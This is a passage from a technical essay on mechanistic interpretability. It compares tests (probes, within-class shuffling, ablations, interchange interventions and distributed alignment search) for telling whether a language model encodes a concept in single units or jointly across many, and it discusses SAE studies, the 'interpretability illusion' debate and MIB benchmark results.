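In SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, features rarely matched simple human categories. For each letter of the alphabet, Zhang and colleagues looked for a feature that covered words beginning with that letter. They took the most specific feature that fired on at least 70 per cent of the relevant tokens, and it closely matched the letter only 5 per cent of the time. The feature for *b* also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The tokens on which two features both fired sometimes shared a clearer meaning. For example, a feature for forms of "add" and a feature for sorting verbs both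 fired on words for adding, inserting and deleting. Other overlaps had no apparent meaning.

The results were different for Top-K SAEs, which keep only the k features with the highest scores on each input and switch the rest off. Across both kinds of SAE, a single Top-K feature gave the best result for 12 of the 15 concepts. Whether a Top-K feature is active depends on the other features' scores as well as its own, so this result may support reading features one at a time less than it seems to. Suppose k is 1 and a feature for fish scores 0.8. It is active if every other feature scores lower, but inactive if a feature for boats scores 0.9. A single Top-K feature can therefore match a concept very well because other features switch it off on inputs where the concept is absent.

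## Tests that separate single-unit from joint encoding

A researcher whose probe predicts the concept well might claim that one unit is enough to predict it, that many units each supply separate evidence, or that the evidence lies only in how the units' activations are related. Different results support each claim. The easiest tests use only recorded activations and labels. Harder tests change activations inside the network, and only these can show which units the network uses.

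### Comparing one unit, small sets and the whole layer

The easiest test to run compares how accurately the best single unit, the best small set of units and the whole layer predict the concept. If the best unit does as well as the layer, it is enough on its own, although other units may carry the same information. If the layer does much better, no single unit is enough, but we can't tell from the gap alone whether the predictor pools information about the concept from several units or uses some units to cancel noise in others.

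The researcher should choose the best unit on one set of examples and report its accuracy on another. If none of a layer's 4,096 units carries information about the concept, the best unit on 200 examples will typically be about 63 per cent accurate by chance, but only about 50 per cent accurate on new examples. Knauer and Rodner corrected for chance by multiplying their p-values by twice the number of neuron–concept pairs. They acknowledge that their test assumes scores are independent across neurons, which ignores the network's structure. Testing the chosen unit on new examples does not require this assumption.

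Comparing a linear probe with a more flexible one on the same units can reveal a concept encoded as parity, because only the flexible probe can decode it. But the flexible probe may be computing the concept rather than reading it from the network. If one unit records whether a noun is plural and another whether it is feminine, the probe can learn to detect nouns with exactly one of these properties, even if the network never uses that combination. A layer jointly encodes every function of the properties it stores, but only in the weak sense that a flexible enough probe could decode it.

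### Shuffling activations within each class

A researcher can test whether a probe relies on relationships between units by shuffling activations, as Daume and colleagues did with brain recordings. The researcher shuffles each unit's activations independently, keeping examples with the concept separate from those without it, then retrains the probe. Each unit is as informative as before, but the shuffling removes any relationship between units within each class.

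After shuffling, the earlier pooled code of 1,000 units is still 99.9 per cent accurate, while accuracy falls from 100 per cent to 54 per cent for the cancellation pair and to 50 per cent for the parity pair. The training and test examples need separate shuffles so that no activation appears in both.

Shuffling can also raise accuracy. In the version of the pooled code where 1 per cent of each unit's variance came from a shared source, decoding from the whole layer was 83 per cent accurate. Shuffling raises this to 99.9 per cent because it makes the shared noise independent across units, so averaging removes it. A layer with both helpful and harmful relationships between units might show no net change, so stable accuracy does not prove that the units are independent given the concept.

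Shuffling can also lower accuracy when each unit is easy to interpret. Suppose a quarter of all texts are about footballers, a quarter are about tennis players, and the rest are not about athletes. One unit detects footballers and another detects tennis players, so together they identify athletes perfectly. After shuffling, both units are off for a quarter of the texts about athletes, and accuracy falls to 87.5 per cent. The units depend on each other only because "athlete" combines two narrower concepts.

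### Removing units and retraining the probe

Removing a unit and retraining the probe on the others shows whether the others can replace it. If two units are copies of each other, accuracy stays at 100 per cent when either is removed. In the cancellation pair, unit 2 is useless alone, but removing it lowers accuracy from 100 to 54 per cent. This test can therefore find a unit that a search for individually informative units would miss.

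To measure redundancy, researchers can keep removing the best remaining unit until the probe does no better than its baseline. Lakretz and colleagues did a short version of this test. Without the two number units, their probe could still identify grammatical number for a few words. High accuracy after many removals could mean either that many units each encode the concept or that the accuracy comes from combining weak evidence across units. Testing units one at a time distinguishes these cases, because a unit that encodes the concept predicts it well alone.

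Removing units one at a time can still miss joint encoding when a layer contains duplicate units. If the layer has two copies of unit 2 from the cancellation pair, removing either one does not reduce the probe's accuracy. Only removing both would show that the probe depends on the noise they carry.

### Random directions and untrained networks

Comparing units with random directions tests whether the network's own axes are special, which a linear probe's accuracy cannot show. Suppose one unit holds the concept c and another holds the noise n. The first unit always predicts c correctly, while half of all random directions do so at most 54 per cent of the time. But in the cancellation pair, about a third of random directions predict the concept better than unit 1 does.

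In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues found that as they rotated a layer of an image-recognition network, fewer of its coordinates matched labelled visual concepts, although the layer remained just as useful for classification. By contrast, Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that individual neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The two studies measured interpretability differently, so whether individual neurons are more interpretable than combinations may depend on the measure.

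The comparison also has to treat both sides equally. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* compared learned features with neurons, principal components and random directions in a language model. The learned features had an advantage because a negative bias followed by ReLU removed their weak, noisy activations. They still did better without the bias, so this filtering did not explain the whole difference. The choice of random directions matters too. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Daniel, 2024) found that earlier baselines for measuring a model's sensitivity to changes in its activations were flawed, because constructing them involved subtracting the original activation.

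An untrained network is another control. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random SAE features with 100 random MLP neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights often received automated scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) found that directions based on clusters of activations were more interpretable than single units in an image-recognition network. Some gap was present even before training, so such a gap alone cannot show that training produced a joint code.

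### Ablating units singly and in pairs

The difference between encoding a concept and using it also matters for SAE features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scored SAE features on how well they matched labelled concepts and on whether changing them had the expected effect. The two scores usually agreed, but larger Top-K SAEs did better on the first without a corresponding improvement on the second.

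Ablating two units separately and then together gives the interaction term defined earlier. Suppose a network averages two copies of a concept, each 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and decides by the sign of the average. Zeroing either copy leaves accuracy at 100 per cent, while zeroing both lowers it to 50 per cent. In a network that reads a parity pair, zeroing either unit alone reduces accuracy to chance.

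Single ablations may therefore be a poor guide to which parts of a network to keep. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that measuring the exact effect of each connection separately did not always identify the best circuit. They suggest that separate effects may not predict the effect of removing several connections together. However, a method that considered many connections at once did not perform best either, and the exact measurements used fewer examples because they took so long.

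### Swapping activations between inputs

Setting a unit to zero may give it a value it never normally has. An interchange intervention, or swap, instead uses an activation from another real input. The researcher runs the network on a source input, records a unit's activation, then runs the network on a base input with that unit set to the recorded value. A simple causal model of the task predicts what the output should be if the unit holds a particular variable. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches this prediction.

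Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example of a network that such swaps misjudge. Its inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and it should output "true" when both are 1. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The network is always right, so one might guess that unit 1 holds p and unit 2 holds q. Suppose the base input has p = 0 and q = 1, and both inputs are 1 in the source. If unit 1 held p, swapping it would make the output "true". But the source gives h₁ = 0.60 and the base gives h₂ = 0.94, for a total of 1.54, so the output stays "false". The network does store p and q separately, but along axes rotated by 20 degrees.

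This is the only one of the 16 combinations of base and source in which swapping unit 1 gives the wrong output, so ten random swaps would miss it about half the time. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers usually estimate interchange accuracy from random samples because testing every combination is often impractical.

Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions to swap. It rotates the activations, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with those from the source, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to the causal model's predictions. For a single direction v of length 1, the new activations are

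h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

The original method fixes the number of directions in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns the number as well.

Comparing swaps of single units with swaps along a learned direction can reveal joint encoding. Suppose a network computes h₁ − h₂ from the cancellation pair, and the concept is present in only one of the base and source. Swapping unit 1 gives the source's answer only 53 per cent of the time, because the two inputs have different noise. Swapping along the direction of h₁ − h₂ gives it every time. The same swap works for a parity pair if later layers supply the nonlinear step by computing |h₁ − h₂|, even though a linear probe cannot decode the concept.

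Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that received four items and had to decide whether the first two and the last two were either both matching pairs or both non-matching pairs. DAS found directions for the two comparisons with 100 per cent interchange accuracy. On both of their tasks, it did at least as well as a brute-force search over groups of units.

Their second task shows that a successful swap can still be misleading. A language model had to judge whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". DAS found a subspace (a set of directions) that seemed to represent this relation, also with 100 per cent accuracy. Closer analysis showed that the subspace contained separate representations of the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, even if the network has not yet computed it. The directions for the matching task could not be split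 into separate representations in this way.

### When a swap uses a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can succeed by activating a pathway the network does not normally use. They constructed a network whose single input x produces the hidden activations (x, 0, x) and whose output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x, which comes from unit 3. Unit 1 also contains x but does not affect the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

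Now suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the component along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap transfers the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit 1 to the dormant unit 2, which makes it falsely appear that the two units together hold the input.

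Makelov and colleagues found evidence of the same effect in GPT-2 small. In sentences like the earlier example about Mary and John, the model uses the position of the repeated name to choose the other name. They used DAS to find a direction for this position in an MLP layer that was not thought to matter, and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later components could not read. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100 per cent means the preference reversed on average.

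| Where they swapped | Learned direction (%) | Without the disconnected part (%) | All activations there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | 46.7 | 13.5 | −8 |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7 | 127.5 | 123.6 |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on activation changes that do not reach the rest of the model. Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. Such directions are easy to find because the MLP projects 3,072 neurons into 768 coordinates, so changes along at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

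Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about distributed representations. They also argue that unit 3 in the three-unit network would fail Makelov and colleagues' test. Removing the disconnected part of unit 3's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this direction changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

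The swap formula assumes a direction of length 1, but that calculation uses a shorter one. Swapping along the rescaled direction changes the output to 5. Swapping along the rescaled remainder of the misleading direction gives the same output, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. Both directions therefore pass the test in the toy network. GPT-2's MLP layer has many connected directions, and the test did separate the two cases in the table for that layer.

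Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is that the effect is too small. Swapping along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one decision, so a component can matter without changing the answer on its own. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the MLP direction holds the name's position. Anyone making such a claim should at least test the direction on new examples, remove its disconnected part and swap the whole component.

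The same issue affects Wu and colleagues' own evidence for joint encoding. They looked for the name's position in the attention heads of layer 8. No single head had an interchange accuracy above roughly zero, and the two most important heads together stayed below 20 per cent. Accuracy approached its maximum only when they combined many heads. But interchange accuracy counts only changes in the final answer, so heads that each contributed a small, separate amount could produce the same result.

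### What benchmarks report

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same tasks. One part tests how well each method finds a variable in a model's activations. DAS learns new directions for the variable, while other methods learn which of a fixed set of coordinates or SAE features to swap. The table gives interchange accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

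| Variable | DAS (%) | Selected coordinates (%) | Selected SAE features (%) | Whole vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct multiple-choice answer | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| A city's country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Whether to carry a one in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions not aligned with single coordinates are generally better units of analysis, and that SAE features are no better than "neurons". But they use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector, and these results come from the residual stream, where the architecture does not give the coordinate axes a special role. The results therefore do not conflict with Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits of SAE features. The method for testing neurons also selects sets of coordinates,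 so even a high score would not show that one coordinate is enough. DAS also has an advantage because it fits its directions to the causal model, while the other methods can only choose among existing ones.

In a later competition on the same benchmark, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that this raised accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B from 58 to 70 per cent for a city's country and from 75 to at least 83 per cent for its continent. They warn that a flexible method, like a flexible probe, may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

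A simpler nonlinear version did no better than DAS on carrying a one, scoring 53 per cent against 54 for DAS. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no variable for the carried one, or may represent it nonlinearly. The first explanation is plausible because the same model uses the periodic neurons described earlier for addition. A search for a variable can fail because the researcher's causal model is wrong, so a failure does not by itself show that the variable is spread over many units.

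### Limits of search and estimation

Even a perfect test for joint encoding would be hard to apply to every set of units. A layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples. At 1,000 tests a second, testing all the pairs would take 2.3 hours, all the triples 132 days, and all the sets of four about 370 years. Building a set one unit at a time is much faster but can miss a parity code.

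Klindt and colleagues could test every pair of units because their layer had only 256. They added the two units' standardised activations and checked whether the images that most activated the sum were more alike than those that most activated the better unit alone. For most pairs the images were less alike, but for a good fraction they were more alike, including some pairs whose activations were uncorrelated. This test could still miss a cancellation pair, because it adds the activations, and extracting the concept from such a pair requires subtracting one from the other.

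Estimates of information create a different problem, because chance patterns in a small sample look like real information. For k on-off units that carry nothing about a concept present in half of N examples, the usual estimate is too high by roughly

(2ᵏ − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

provided that N is large and all combinations of activations are about equally common. With 10,000 examples, the error is 0.00007 bits for one unit but 0.074 bits for ten. That is about as much information as ten units in the pooled code really carry. Because the error grows much faster than the number of units, it can look like synergy. A researcher can estimate it by shuffling the labels across all the examples and measuring how much information seems to remain.

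### The tests applied to four codes

The table gives test results, in percentages, for four codes: two exact copies of the concept, the cancellation pair, the parity pair and the original pooled code of 1,000 units. For the last four tests, the network averages the copies, computes h₁ − h₂ for the cancellation pair and |h₁ − h₂| for the parity pair, and adds up the pooled units. The swaps are between inputs that differ in the concept, and their figures show how often the network gives the answer for the source input.

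| Test | Copied unit | Cancellation pair | Parity pair | Pooled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single unit | 100 | 54 | 50 | 54 |
| All units, linear probe | 100 | 100 | At most 75 | 99.9 |
| All units, flexible probe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Flexible probe after shuffling within classes | 100 | 54 | 50 | 99.9 |
| Flexible probe without the best unit | 100 | 50 | 50 | 99.9 |
| Network with one unit set to zero | 100 | 50 or 54 | 50 | 99.9 |
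| Network with two units set to zero | 50 | 50 | 50 | 99.9 |
| Swapping the best single unit | Tie | 53 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Swapping along the best direction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Conclusion | Either unit is enough, and neither is necessary | Unit 1 carries a weak signal, and unit 2 is needed to remove its noise | Only the two units together carry the concept | Each unit carries a little separate evidence |
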